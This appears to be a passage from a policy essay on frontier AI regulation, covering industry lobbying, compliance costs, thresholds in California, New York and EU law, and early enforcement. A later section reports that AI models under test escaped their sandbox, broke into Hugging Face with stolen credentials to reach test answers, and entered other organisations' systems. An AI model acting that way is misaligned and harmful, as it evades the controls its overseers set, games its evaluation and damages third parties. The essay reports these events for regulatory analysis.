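Election spending shows which policies companies and their executives will pay to support. Leading the Future, a network of political action committees that opposes most state AI regulation, announced funding of more than $100 million. Its backers include Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Politico reported that the network spent well over $1 million against the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, the lead sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. By then, OpenAI was recommending that law as a model for other states. Brockman's money is his own, not OpenAI's, but lawmakers considering whether to sponsor a stricter bill may not care about the difference.

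Meta announced two political committees of its own, each with tens of millions of dollars. Committees backed by Meta and Google spent $10.7 million on ten races for the California legislature.

On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Anthropic employees donated more than $64,000 to Massachusetts candidates and committees while the state considered its bill (Beale, 2026, *Anthropic Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns*). OpenAI pledged $10 million to a California group that campaigns for rules on children's use of AI, after proposing a ballot measure that competed with one from the child-safety organisation Common Sense Media.

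The leading developers are funding campaigns on opposite sides, which they would not do if they had a common plan to regulate their rivals. The money for the campaigns against state mandates comes from the president of a leading developer, Google (also a leader), Meta (a follower) and an investor in startups.

### The record in one place

The table shows the position taken by each company or its chief executive. "Mixed" means that the position was qualified or changed over time. The table does not count a trade group's opposition as opposition by its members, so Google and Meta have several empty entries.

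| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, amended version (2024) | Mixed | Opposed | Opposed | Opposed | Supported |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Supported | Mixed | No position found | Mixed | No position found |
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | Supported | Supported | Supported | Opposed | Mixed |
| Federal pre-emption of state AI laws (2025) | Opposed | Supported | Supported | Supported | No position found |
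| New York RAISE Act (2025–26) | Mixed | Mixed | No position found | No position found | No position found |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Supported | Supported | No position found | No position found | No position found |
| Massachusetts Senate proposal (2026) | Supported | Opposed | Opposed | No position found | No position found |
| Call for a slower pace (September 2026) | Supported | Supported | Supported | No position found | Supported |

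The last row comes closest to what the theory predicts. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk all backed Amodei's call to slow the improvement of frontier models. A coordinated slowdown is the measure most likely to work like a cartel, and consumers soon sued the four men's companies over it. But backing an appeal is easier than backing a statute, and few others in the industry supported Amodei's detailed November outline for legislation.

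On the mandates themselves, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were all in favour only once, when they signed a voluntary code based on a law that already bound them. Followers also fit the theory only in part. Meta mostly resisted, as the theory predicts, but Musk supported the strictest of the California bills.

The leading developers' opposition to SB 1047 counts against a simple story in which they conspire to regulate everyone else, and it undermines the claim that the bill was a device for protecting them. It doesn't refute the economics behind that story, because Salop and Scheffman's model predicts that a firm will support a rule only if the rule raises rivals' costs sufficiently more than its own. SB 1047 put nearly all its costs on the largest developers.

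### What could explain Anthropic's support

Anthropic backed more of these mandates than any other leading developer, so suspicion of capture falls mainly on it. Whatever its motives, a company gains from a rule that requires what it already does or plans to do. Anthropic already published a safety framework when it endorsed SB 53, so the law would have required little new of it. By the time it asked for a law requiring outside evaluators, it was arranging to admit them anyway.

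The amendments Anthropic proposed in 2024 are more informative because they show what it wanted when it could ask for anything. Most would have reduced its own obligations. It wanted more time to report incidents, narrower whistleblower protections and no regulator with the power to set standards. It also asked the legislature to delete a section requiring uniform prices for computing power and AI models, arguing that the section was unrelated to catastrophes. These requests are consistent with the concern that a company will support regulation in general while trying to weaken its specific requirements.

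Anthropic's proposals fit badly with the theory that companies lobby for rules that raise their rivals' costs, because they would have reduced the burden on smaller competitors. Anthropic proposed that the state should be able to raise the threshold for covered models, which would have let it release followers from the rules as computing became cheaper. It also proposed that a company fine-tuning someone else's model should be covered only if it spent $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever was greater. For a model that cost $500 million, that meant $50 million of fine-tuning, far more than most startups could afford.

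Anthropic has also been fairly consistent about when rules should become stricter. In August 2024 it told Newsom that detailed requirements might make sense in "as little as 2-3 years", once the industry knew what worked, and Amodei called for mandatory testing 22 months later. But Anthropic's market position improved greatly in that time, so a rule that would have burdened it in 2024 could have become an advantage by 2026.

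### What could explain OpenAI's changes

OpenAI asked Congress for licensing in 2023 but opposed SB 1047 in 2024. It resisted SB 53 in 2025, then adopted it as a model. It supported a liability shield and compulsory audits within about a month of each other, and it opposed the reviews in Massachusetts. This record is hard to explain by a wish to hurt rivals through regulation, since OpenAI passed up several chances to do so, or by fear of catastrophe, since it supported the liability shield.

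A simpler explanation is that OpenAI wanted one national rule it could accept, and changed its tactics as the chances of getting one changed. While a veto was possible, it argued for leaving regulation to the federal government. Once California had acted and Congress had not, OpenAI's best available outcome was for other states to copy California. This explains its pressure on New York and its opposition to Massachusetts. It is also close to Lehane's own account, and the behavior it describes looks much more like containing regulation than using it against competitors.

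OpenAI's support for audits in Illinois fits the capture theory less well. The audits went beyond the laws in California and New York, so OpenAI gave up some uniformity by supporting them. It may have concluded that accepting an audit of its own promises was an easy way to head off something stricter. Alternatively, its view of the risks may have changed, or it may have thought the public would not trust AI companies without outside checks, which is the reason Lehane gave for wanting government involvement. Calvin, who had every reason to prefer a cynical explanation, said OpenAI's position in Illinois looked like a deliberate reset.

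### Evidence that would separate the motives

If a company supported a rule that raised its own costs more than its rivals' costs, that would be the clearest sign that it was not trying to put them at a disadvantage by raising their costs. In the earlier example, a rule added $9 to the small firms' cost per unit, and the price rose by $4. If the rule had also added $9 to the dominant firm's cost per unit, that firm would have lost $5 on each of its 60 units, or $300 in all. In that model, the price always rises by less than the rivals' cost per unit, so a dominant firm whose own cost per unit rises as much as theirs must end up worse off.

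Musk's support for SB 1047 may be the best example on record of lobbying against a company's own competitive interest, since xAI had the most catching up to do. Anthropic's 2024 proposal on liability is a weaker example. Wealthy developers have more to lose from lawsuits than poor ones, but the proposal would also have favoured companies with good safety protocols, and Anthropic believed its own was among the best. A better test would be whether Anthropic supports a costly duty that it does not already perform but one of its main competitors does.

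Such support could still be selfish in another way. A reputation for caution helps a company hire researchers and win customers, and these benefits may outweigh even serious drawbacks of endorsing a bill. The timing of an endorsement can help show whether this is the motive. A company gives up little and has little effect by endorsing a bill that is about to pass by 52 votes to 5, but it uses up political influence by defending a bill that may fail and that the rest of the industry opposes.

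A company's private requests would reveal more than its public letters. Lobbying filings in California and Washington list the bills a company worked on and the money it spent, but not what it asked for. Anthropic's and OpenAI's letters on SB 1047 and OpenAI's August 2025 letter to Newsom about SB 53 are unusually useful because anyone can compare them with the bills. But the letters do not show what either company's lobbyists asked for in private meetings with lawmakers and governors' offices.

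Another test is whether a company's lobbying changes when its market position does. If Anthropic fell behind and still wanted compulsory testing of every frontier model, its critics would need an explanation other than capture. The Massachusetts negotiations could provide evidence sooner. OpenAI wants the state to settle for the Illinois audit, which Anthropic has already endorsed. If Anthropic keeps pressing for the more frequent reviews instead of accepting that compromise, it will be asking for a burden it could easily have avoided.

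## Whether compliance costs fall hardest on small developers

Most of the duties in these laws impose fixed costs, so they can burden small developers more than large ones even if nobody intended that. How much this matters depends on how much compliance costs.

### What the published estimates show

The most detailed estimate of compliance costs is The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). It covers a draft that the European Parliament favoured, which differs from the final Act, and The Future Society was arguing for stricter rules.

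The Future Society assumed that each model would need five extra employees for three months, at San Francisco salaries, to run internal evaluations. It added a third to that time for every tenfold increase in computing power. It estimated the cost of outside evaluation from conversations with experts and from comparable industries, and set documentation and quality management at a flat €360,000, based largely on the European Commission's 2021 figures. The totals below are the sum of these costs.

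| Training compute (operations) | Compliance cost per model | Total investment in the model | Compliance as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €0.8 million | €61 million | 1.3% |
| 10^25 | €1.0 million | €234 million | 0.4% |
| 10^26 | €1.4 million | €1,993 million | 0.07% |

Compliance costs rise by only about 70% when computing power increases a hundredfold, so they take up the largest share of the budget for the smallest model.

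The shares are probably too low for a company that rents its chips, because the investment figures include buying all the hardware. The European Commission puts the cost of training a model at 10^25 operations in the tens of millions of euros. If training costs €40 million, compliance would cost about 2.5% of that, six times the share in the table. The compliance estimate also assumes that the developer already has people testing its models, so a follower without such staff would pay more.

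The closest thing to an official US estimate of the compliance burden comes from a rule the Commerce Department proposed in the Federal Register (2024). It would have required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to report to the government every quarter. The department expected this to take 5,000 hours a year across all the affected companies, and it thought there were at most 15 of them. That is about 333 hours per company if there were 15, or 1,000 if there were five. The rule never took effect, because President Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025.

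SIIA (2024), a software trade association, replied that its members' experience suggested considerably more time, but it gave no figure of its own. It also said that quarterly reports might particularly burden startups.

In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US* (2025), Will Rinehart of the free-market American Enterprise Institute asked three AI chatbots to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours compliance would take. For the Commerce rule, their estimates for the first year were 280, 380 and 1,140 hours. One was below the official figure and another was close to it. Rinehart nevertheless concluded from this and similar exercises that officials systematically underestimate the burden. He also cites a government review of official paperwork estimates, which found large errors in both directions.

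In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) used a similar method to estimate the hours needed to comply with the RAISE Act. The chatbots' estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours a year after that. At $148 an hour, a consultant's rate that he quotes in the earlier article, the first year would cost roughly $160,000 to $420,000. The estimates were based on a draft that still required outside audits, but they count only hours and so leave out the auditor's fee. They are also guesses, because no company had yet done the work.

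Nobody seems to have published a comparable figure for SB 53. Compliance should cost less than it would have under SB 1047. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the later law left out SB 1047's annual audits and pre-training protections.

A company that complies with one of these laws has already done much of the work needed to comply with the next. CSIS found that the frameworks it compared share the same core duties, which are to write and publish a safety framework and to assess and reduce risks. Under the New York State Senate's text of the amended RAISE Act, a developer can also meet its transparency duty through a system card, the technical report many developers already publish with a new model.

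### A fixed cost of $5 million

All of these estimates are well below $5 million a year for a developer with one model, so testing with that figure is deliberately pessimistic. By The Future Society's numbers, a developer would have to release about four of the largest models in a year to spend that much.

| Annual revenue | $5 million as a share of revenue | Full duties under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|
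| $50 million | 10% | No |
| $500 million | 1% | Only above this line |
| $10 billion | 0.05% | Yes, if it trains a frontier model |

The company in the first row pays 200 times as large a share as the one in the last. The first company is also about the size of the largest small businesses in this industry, for which the Commerce Department's proposal used a limit of $47 million in revenue. A 10% charge could easily wipe out its profit.

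SB 53 spares small developers most of the cost. The objection has more force in Europe, where Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to any company whose model poses systemic risk. The preamble calls for simpler ways for small companies to comply, but the Act doesn't exempt them.

Revenue can be a misleading measure of the burden, however, when a company has just begun selling. Suppose the company earning $50 million has spent $200 million training its model. Its compliance costs are then 10% of its revenue but only 2.5% of its training costs. Investors who funded the training run are unlikely to withdraw because of an extra 2.5%.

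Small developers might worry more about staff. If compliance takes five people for three months, it occupies an eighth of the staff at a startup with 40 employees, but only one in 800 at a company with 4,000. The people who understand the model well enough to evaluate it may also be the ones needed to build the next version.

### Workplace safety and pollution rules

Economists have looked for this effect in other industries. In *Predation through Regulation*, Bartel and Thomas (1985) used data on American manufacturing industries from 1974 to 1978 to test whether the effect of workplace safety and environmental rules on wages and profits depended on the size of an industry's workplaces, among other things. They measured the burden of safety rules by the fines inspectors imposed, and that of environmental rules by what companies spent on controlling pollution.

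Bartel and Thomas found that regulation lowered wages in industries with small workplaces and raised them in industries with large ones. Their coefficients imply that, for an industry with average union membership and an average location, the effect changed from negative to positive at about 52 employees per workplace. They argued that larger firms gained an advantage over smaller rivals and that the larger firms' workers received much of the gain.

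Bartel and Thomas's results on profits give the capture theory less support. Workplace size had a weak effect, which stopped growing at about 205 employees. In industries that were average in other respects, regulation reduced profits at every workplace size they tabulated, though by less where workplaces were larger. Profits rose only in heavily unionised industries and in those concentrated in the north of the country. They trusted their profit data less than their wage data, but the profit results matter more for the theory, because companies lobby for rules to increase their profits.

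They also found that inspectors had targeted small firms more heavily per worker, though this had largely stopped by 1978. They could not tell how much of small firms' disadvantage came from this targeting and how much from the cost of complying. By contrast, the American frontier laws impose civil penalties only on large developers.

The evidence on pollution rules is stronger. *How Large and Small Plants Fare under Environmental Regulation* (Pashigian, 1983) compared the 20 manufacturing industries with the highest pollution-control costs to the 20 with the lowest. These costs averaged 4.7% of value added (sales minus purchased materials) in the high-cost group and were below 0.1% in the low-cost group.

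He defined small plants so that they made up a quarter of each industry's plants in 1958. In the high-cost industries, their market share rose from 25% in 1958 to 30.2% in 1972, about when Congress passed the main federal pollution laws. It fell back to 25% by 1977, while small plants in the low-cost industries gained share between 1972 and 1977.

Energy prices also jumped in the 1970s, so Pashigian's regression on 220 industries controlled for energy prices, market growth and workplace safety rules. He estimated that small plants in the high-cost industries would have held about 32% of the market in 1977 without environmental regulation. By that estimate, the rules reduced their share by about seven percentage points, or more than a fifth. Workplace safety rules mattered less in his results, and he could not be sure whether they helped or hurt small plants.

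Some of the effect may have come from Congress setting stricter pollution standards for new plants than for existing ones, which directly protected established companies. The EU's AI Act gives a milder advantage of this kind by allowing models already on the market before August 2025 two more years to comply. But developers replace their models so often that the extra time helps them little.

### Europe's data protection law

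The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU began to enforce in May 2018, is a closer comparison because it covers digital products and relies heavily on documentation. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked which outside vendors more than 27,000 popular websites used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. A week after enforcement began, websites' use of these vendors for EU visitors had fallen by 15%. Websites were more likely to drop smaller vendors, and a measure of vendor concentration rose by 17%. Vendors owned by Google and Facebook gained market share.

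Both overall changes had faded by the end of 2018, but they lasted among advertising vendors, which regulators watched most closely. The results would have looked much worse in a study that stopped after a month.

In this case small vendors lost business because their customers dropped them, perhaps thinking a well-known vendor was legally safer. Something similar could happen to AI developers, even those a law exempts. If a bank's lawyers come to expect a published framework and an audit report from every AI supplier, a startup without them may lose the contract.

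Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, found larger and more lasting damage. They followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. By their estimate, GDPR drove out about a third of available apps, and the number of new apps fell by half. Using an economic model, they estimated that consumers would get about a third less benefit from apps in the long run. Much of that loss comes from apps that nobody made, because it is hard to predict which new apps will become popular.

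### How far this carries over to frontier AI

An individual can build an app for a few thousand dollars, so compliance costs of a similar size can double the cost of the project. In the example above, compliance added 2.5% to the cost of a training run. The fall in app entry is therefore very weak evidence about how many companies will train frontier models, but stronger evidence about what would happen if a law reached the thousands of small companies that build products on those models.

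The frontier laws mostly do not apply to those companies. Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that regulating models burdens developers and leaves users freer, while regulating uses can be just as onerous and often more so. Rinehart collected official estimates that show the difference in scale. California's privacy rules on automated decisions could apply to as many as 52,326 businesses and cost each one $21,874 to $32,810 in the first year. The Commerce Department expected its rule for frontier developers to apply to no more than 15.

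The pollution evidence applies better to AI, since copper smelters and paper mills also need a lot of capital before they can open. But the affected industries spent 4.7% of value added on pollution control every year. Even if compliance cost $5 million, which is a pessimistic assumption, a developer just above California's revenue threshold would spend 1% of its revenue on it, and a bigger developer would spend a smaller share. The effect on small developers should be correspondingly weaker.

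Compliance costs stay small relative to training costs only if training remains expensive. If the price of a $200 million training run fell to $25 million, a $5 million compliance cost would rise from 2.5% to 20% of the price of training, and small developers would have much better reason to complain about the rule.

### The threshold dilemma

Exempting small companies leaves followers free to skip safeguards, while covering everyone keeps some followers from ever starting.

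To see what the choice depends on, suppose ten followers could enter the market, and each would save customers $20 million a year by competing with the leaders. Complying with the rules would cost each follower $5 million a year. Three expect to earn less than that, so they would stay out if the law covered them. Assume that exempt followers skip their safeguards and that covered followers eliminate the danger. The table gives amounts in millions of dollars a year and leaves out profits and the cost of the safeguards themselves.

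| | Followers that enter | Savings for customers | Compliance cost | Net benefit if each unprotected model does 5 in expected harm | Net benefit if each does 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt followers | 10 | 200 | 0 | 150 | −300 |
| Cover followers | 7 | 140 | 35 | 105 | 105 |

Exemption is better if each unprotected model does less than $9.5 million in expected harm a year, and coverage is better above that. A 0.1% annual chance of a $5 billion disaster is an expected harm of $5 million a year, and a 1% chance is $50 million. Nobody can measure such small probabilities well enough to tell these two cases apart with confidence. So people who agree on compliance costs can still disagree about exemptions, as Sacks and Amodei probably would.

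The first three state frontier laws nearly exempt trailing developers with less than $500 million in revenue. Supporters who cite that exemption to answer the charge that the laws crush startups also have to acknowledge how much it weakens their own argument about free-riding.

### Compute, revenue and spending as dividing lines

A threshold can be based on the computing power used to train a model or on the developer's revenue or spending, and each choice exempts different companies.

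Of the three, compute comes closest to measuring danger, because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable. But as chips get cheaper and training methods improve, a fixed compute threshold can end up covering startups with ordinary models while missing some dangerous models.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department wrote that the threshold of 10^26 operations exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", but Grok 3 probably passed it five months later.

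A developer planning a training run of 1.05 × 10^26 operations can avoid the rules by making the run 5% smaller, with little effect on the model. One planning 10^27 would have to cut its run by 90%, which nobody would do to save $5 million. Avoidance should therefore be a problem mainly among developers whose planned runs are close to the threshold.

Those companies may not need to shrink their training runs if they can choose which computation to count. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) points out that there is no standard for this. A follower that uses 8 × 10^25 operations to train its model and another 4 × 10^25 to generate training data with a different model would exceed the threshold only if both count.

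The paper identified only two sets of public guidelines, one from the Frontier Model Forum and the other a draft from the European Commission. SIIA had asked the Commerce Department to follow the Forum's method when deciding which models to cover. That would have let the leading developers use a technical detail that few legislators would read to help decide which of their competitors the rule covered.

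Revenue is a better guide to whether a company can afford to comply, and it is harder to manipulate without giving up sales. At a 20% profit margin, a company needs $25 million in extra revenue to earn back a $5 million compliance cost. If the rules apply from $500 million in revenue, its owners would in theory rather earn $499 million than anything from $500 million to about $524 million. Companies in France do respond to such thresholds. Many labour rules there start to apply at 50 employees, and *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) found that many companies stop just short of that size. It estimated that the cost of the rules to companies was equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour. But an AI company that doubles its revenue every year will usually pass from below $500 million to well above $524 million within a year.

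A revenue threshold can miss dangerous models, because a model can be dangerous before its developer earns much revenue. The state laws use revenue from the previous calendar year, so a developer that earned $400 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027 would not count as a large developer until January 2028. By then, millions of people could have been using its model for a year.

Thresholds based on training spending cover well-funded companies before they have customers. New York's legislature originally used one, and National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) describes the agreement to replace it with the $500 million revenue test. A spending threshold adjusts automatically as computing gets cheaper, because a small company that can train a powerful model for $10 million stays below a $100 million threshold. That protects startups but also exempts followers that have found the cheapest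 way to copy a leading developer.

The original RAISE Act tried to close this gap with a much lower threshold of $5 million for models made by distillation. Burgher Gray's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), a law firm's critique, objected that this would cover well-funded startups far from the frontier. That is true, but a startup that copies a dangerous ability for $6 million may have the model the public most needs protection from. The amended law has no separate threshold for distilled models, so it covers them only if they exceed 10^26 operations, like any other model.

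| Threshold | What it does for small entrants | Which followers it misses | Effect of cheaper training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Protects them only while computing is expensive | Those using more efficient methods or distillation | Cheaper chips bring in smaller companies; better methods let capable models escape |
| Revenue | Protects them well | Those with dangerous models and few sales | Little direct effect |
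| Spending | Protects those that train cheaply | Those that copy leaders at low cost | Fewer models of a given capability are covered |

Combining two tests doesn't solve this. If a developer must exceed both thresholds to be covered, as with compute and revenue in the state laws, followers can avoid the law by staying under either one. If exceeding one is enough, the law covers more of the small companies that each test was meant to exempt.

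### Separating the paperwork from the protection

Lawmakers can ease the dilemma by setting different thresholds for different duties. Unlike audits, classifiers add about the same percentage to a startup's computing bill as to a leading developer's. A law could therefore require safeguards such as classifiers for every model with a dangerous capability, but require lengthy documentation and annual audits only from large companies.

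Someone would still have to check that the small developers' safeguards worked, and a government could pay for this. The Future Society puts the cost of an outside evaluation at about €100,000 to €410,000 per model, so evaluating one model from each of 20 small developers would cost about €2 million to €8 million. That is small compared with the harm these laws are meant to prevent, though finding qualified evaluators may be harder than finding the money.

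Large developers must register under New York's RAISE Act by 1 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, and the law charges them "pro rata shares" of the cost of administering it. The burden on the smaller companies among them will depend on how those shares are calculated. Suppose the bill is $10 million and only two companies pay it, one with $600 million in revenue and the other with $19.4 billion. If they split it equally, each pays $5 million, or 0.8% of the smaller company's revenue and 0.03% of the larger one's. If they split it by revenue, the smaller company pays $300,000 and the larger one $9.7 million.

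The legislature could extend that charge to cover evaluations of small developers' models. The leaders would then pay to test their competitors' models, so a leader that supported the change would be accepting a cost its smaller rivals escaped.

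## Whether the rules change what developers do

A legal minimum ends free-riding only if trailing developers add safeguards they would otherwise have skipped. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and the European Commission has had enforcement powers since August 2026. Most of the evidence so far concerns the leading developers, which already had the most safeguards.

### Most frameworks came before the law

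The five main American developers had all published safety frameworks before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Meta and xAI followed in February 2025, although xAI's was a draft that it finished in August.

A voluntary promise probably explains the last two dates. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies agreed to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. CSIS counts 20 signatories. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found 12 published frameworks. Most signatories had therefore kept the promise even though there was no penalty for breaking it, but a sizeable minority had not.

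SB 53 may have done more for transparency reports, which developers sometimes published late. Google published a safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after releasing the model in March 2025, and xAI published one for Grok 4 about six weeks after its release that July. California law now requires large developers to publish the report by the time they release the model, so the same delay would be illegal today. Counting late reports would be a simple way to test whether the law works.

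### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation of a breach came five weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, on 5 February 2026. Altman said it was the company's first model to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in the Preparedness Framework. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could fully automate a cyberattack, but applied its most extensive cyber safeguards as a precaution, including automated monitoring and restricted access to the most advanced capabilities.

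The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained about a different set of safeguards, which protect against misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deceiving its developers or hiding its abilities. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the framework requires these safeguards for models with high cyber risk. The Midas Project saw no sign that OpenAI had put them in place, and argued that the company had broken a promise that SB 53 made binding.

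OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It read its framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. Based on tests and the judgment of internal experts, it had concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it relied on indirect tests. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin of Encode said the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

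The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no penalty over the release appears to have followed.

Without a published framework, the Midas Project would have had nothing to measure the release against, and without SB 53 it could have accused OpenAI only of breaking a promise. But OpenAI wrote the promise, interpreted it and designed the tests that showed it had complied. If a court accepted OpenAI's interpretation, other developers would learn that vague wording is useful, but if the court rejected it, they might write less demanding frameworks. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach embarrassing because the law requires so little.

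### A cyberattack that California's law did not cover

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its models could hack with their usual safety filters turned off. The test environment could reach the internet only through a service that fetched software packages. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to get online. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke into its systems with stolen credentials. Mission Local reported that about 700 AI agents joined the attack.

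OpenAI did not have to report any of this to California. An official from the Office of Emergency Services testified at a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". Nobody had died or been injured, and the law does not count a model's deception during the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the incident.

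The public learned about it anyway, because Hugging Face and OpenAI disclosed it. Anthropic then searched 141,000 of its own test logs and found three cases in which its models had entered the systems of real organisations. One of its managers described the search at the hearing, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). Meta also disclosed incidents. One company's embarrassment seems to have led to more disclosure than the reporting duty did.

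Voluntary disclosure leaves gaps. Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to a May attack on a German website, which the company had not made public. California's attorney general says OpenAI has since admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

The number of incidents developers have reported to the state is not public. Under the text of SB 53 published by Sidley, large developers also send their summaries of risks from internal use confidentially. The Office of Emergency Services must produce an anonymised summary of incidents each year from January 2027. At the August hearing, the privacy committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

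Some information sharing predates the law. The Future of Life Institute (2025) describes an agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, to exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities. That information goes to other companies, so it doesn't help a legislature decide whether the law is strict enough.

### California sues under older laws

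Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the hack in August and subpoenaed OpenAI on 29 September. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) also said his office was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law. Fifteen states also demanded information from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

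Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out for a problem every major AI lab has found. He said OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the attack.

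The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which are much older than SB 53. The unfair competition law can cover conduct that breaks other statutes, so the complaint could still rely on SB 53. But the state evidently did not need a new AI law to bring its most serious case so far against a frontier developer.

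That supports those who prefer to rely on general law, which could reach a small follower in the same way. The case also shows the limits of general law. The state acted four months after the attack, and according to its complaint, OpenAI answered the subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted documents. A good reporting duty would have given the state much of the information it sought without a dispute.

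The two kinds of law can also work together. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own policies. Such a claim is easier to make when a company has had to describe its safeguards publicly.

### The first months of European enforcement

The AI Office spent its first year helping developers comply with the AI Act. It calls technical discussions with them its "first tool of choice" and uses its formal powers when those discussions are not enough, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It also chairs a taskforce for the 29 companies that have signed the Code of Practice, according to *GPAI Signatory Taskforce*.

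The AI Office used its new powers within weeks. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. The questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

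OpenAI and Anthropic had to answer questions about their agents' attacks on outside organisations after the EU's AI Office found the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews' reporting. Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers the incidents. One likely difficulty is that the Act's duties concern models on the European market, and one of the models that attacked Hugging Face was an unreleased prototype. Euractiv has nevertheless reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the hack under the Act. If so, OpenAI told the EU about an event that it had no duty to report in California.

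On 11 September a Commission spokesman told developers that it was "high time" to get their models under control and that the EU could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously raised that possibility in connection with specific incidents. No fine or recall appears to have followed by early December.

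Companies that refused to sign the Code still face scrutiny. The requests went to more companies than the 29 signatories, so some non-signatories probably received them. The Commission's 2025 guidelines also warn that companies outside the Code may face more requests for information, because the AI Office knows less about how they comply. This applies to Meta, and to xAI on transparency and copyright. The prospect of more requests makes refusal inconvenient, but it is too early to say whether it has led either company to add a safeguard.

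### Whether the followers have caught up

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, asks a panel of outside experts to grade leading developers in its AI Safety Index. The experts consider more than 30 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. An A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0.

| Developer | July 2025 | December 2025 |
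|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 |
| Z.ai | 0.62 | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 |

The three leaders moved closer together, but Anthropic's lead over the average of Meta and xAI stayed at about 1.5 points. The largest gains came from two Chinese developers, Z.ai and DeepSeek. Small score changes mean little, because the indicators and the panel also changed. Both editions came out before SB 53 took effect, so they mainly provide a baseline for judging its effects.

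The 2026 evidence is less encouraging. KQED reported that the latest index of nine companies found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause development at certain danger points. The gap between companies can close because the leaders do less, which is the opposite of what supporters of a common minimum want.

SB 53 could have contributed to this, since a company that must keep its promises has a reason to make fewer. But Anthropic attributed its own change to competition, and its shift began with concerns that have little to do with California. The law's effects are also hard to separate from other influences. The European Code arrived at about the same time, five developers agreed to federal testing, and the summer's cyberattacks caused widespread alarm.

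The clearest change in conduct was OpenAI's pause and tighter security after the Hugging Face attack. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in August the company also asked the state to require stronger cybersecurity and the monitoring of models during training and evaluation. SB 53 had required none of this. A company that has not yet had such an accident, or has not noticed one, has less reason to spend money on these measures.

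### Why a self-written standard may not equalise costs

According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what developers disclose. Developers' frameworks can therefore vary widely in strength.

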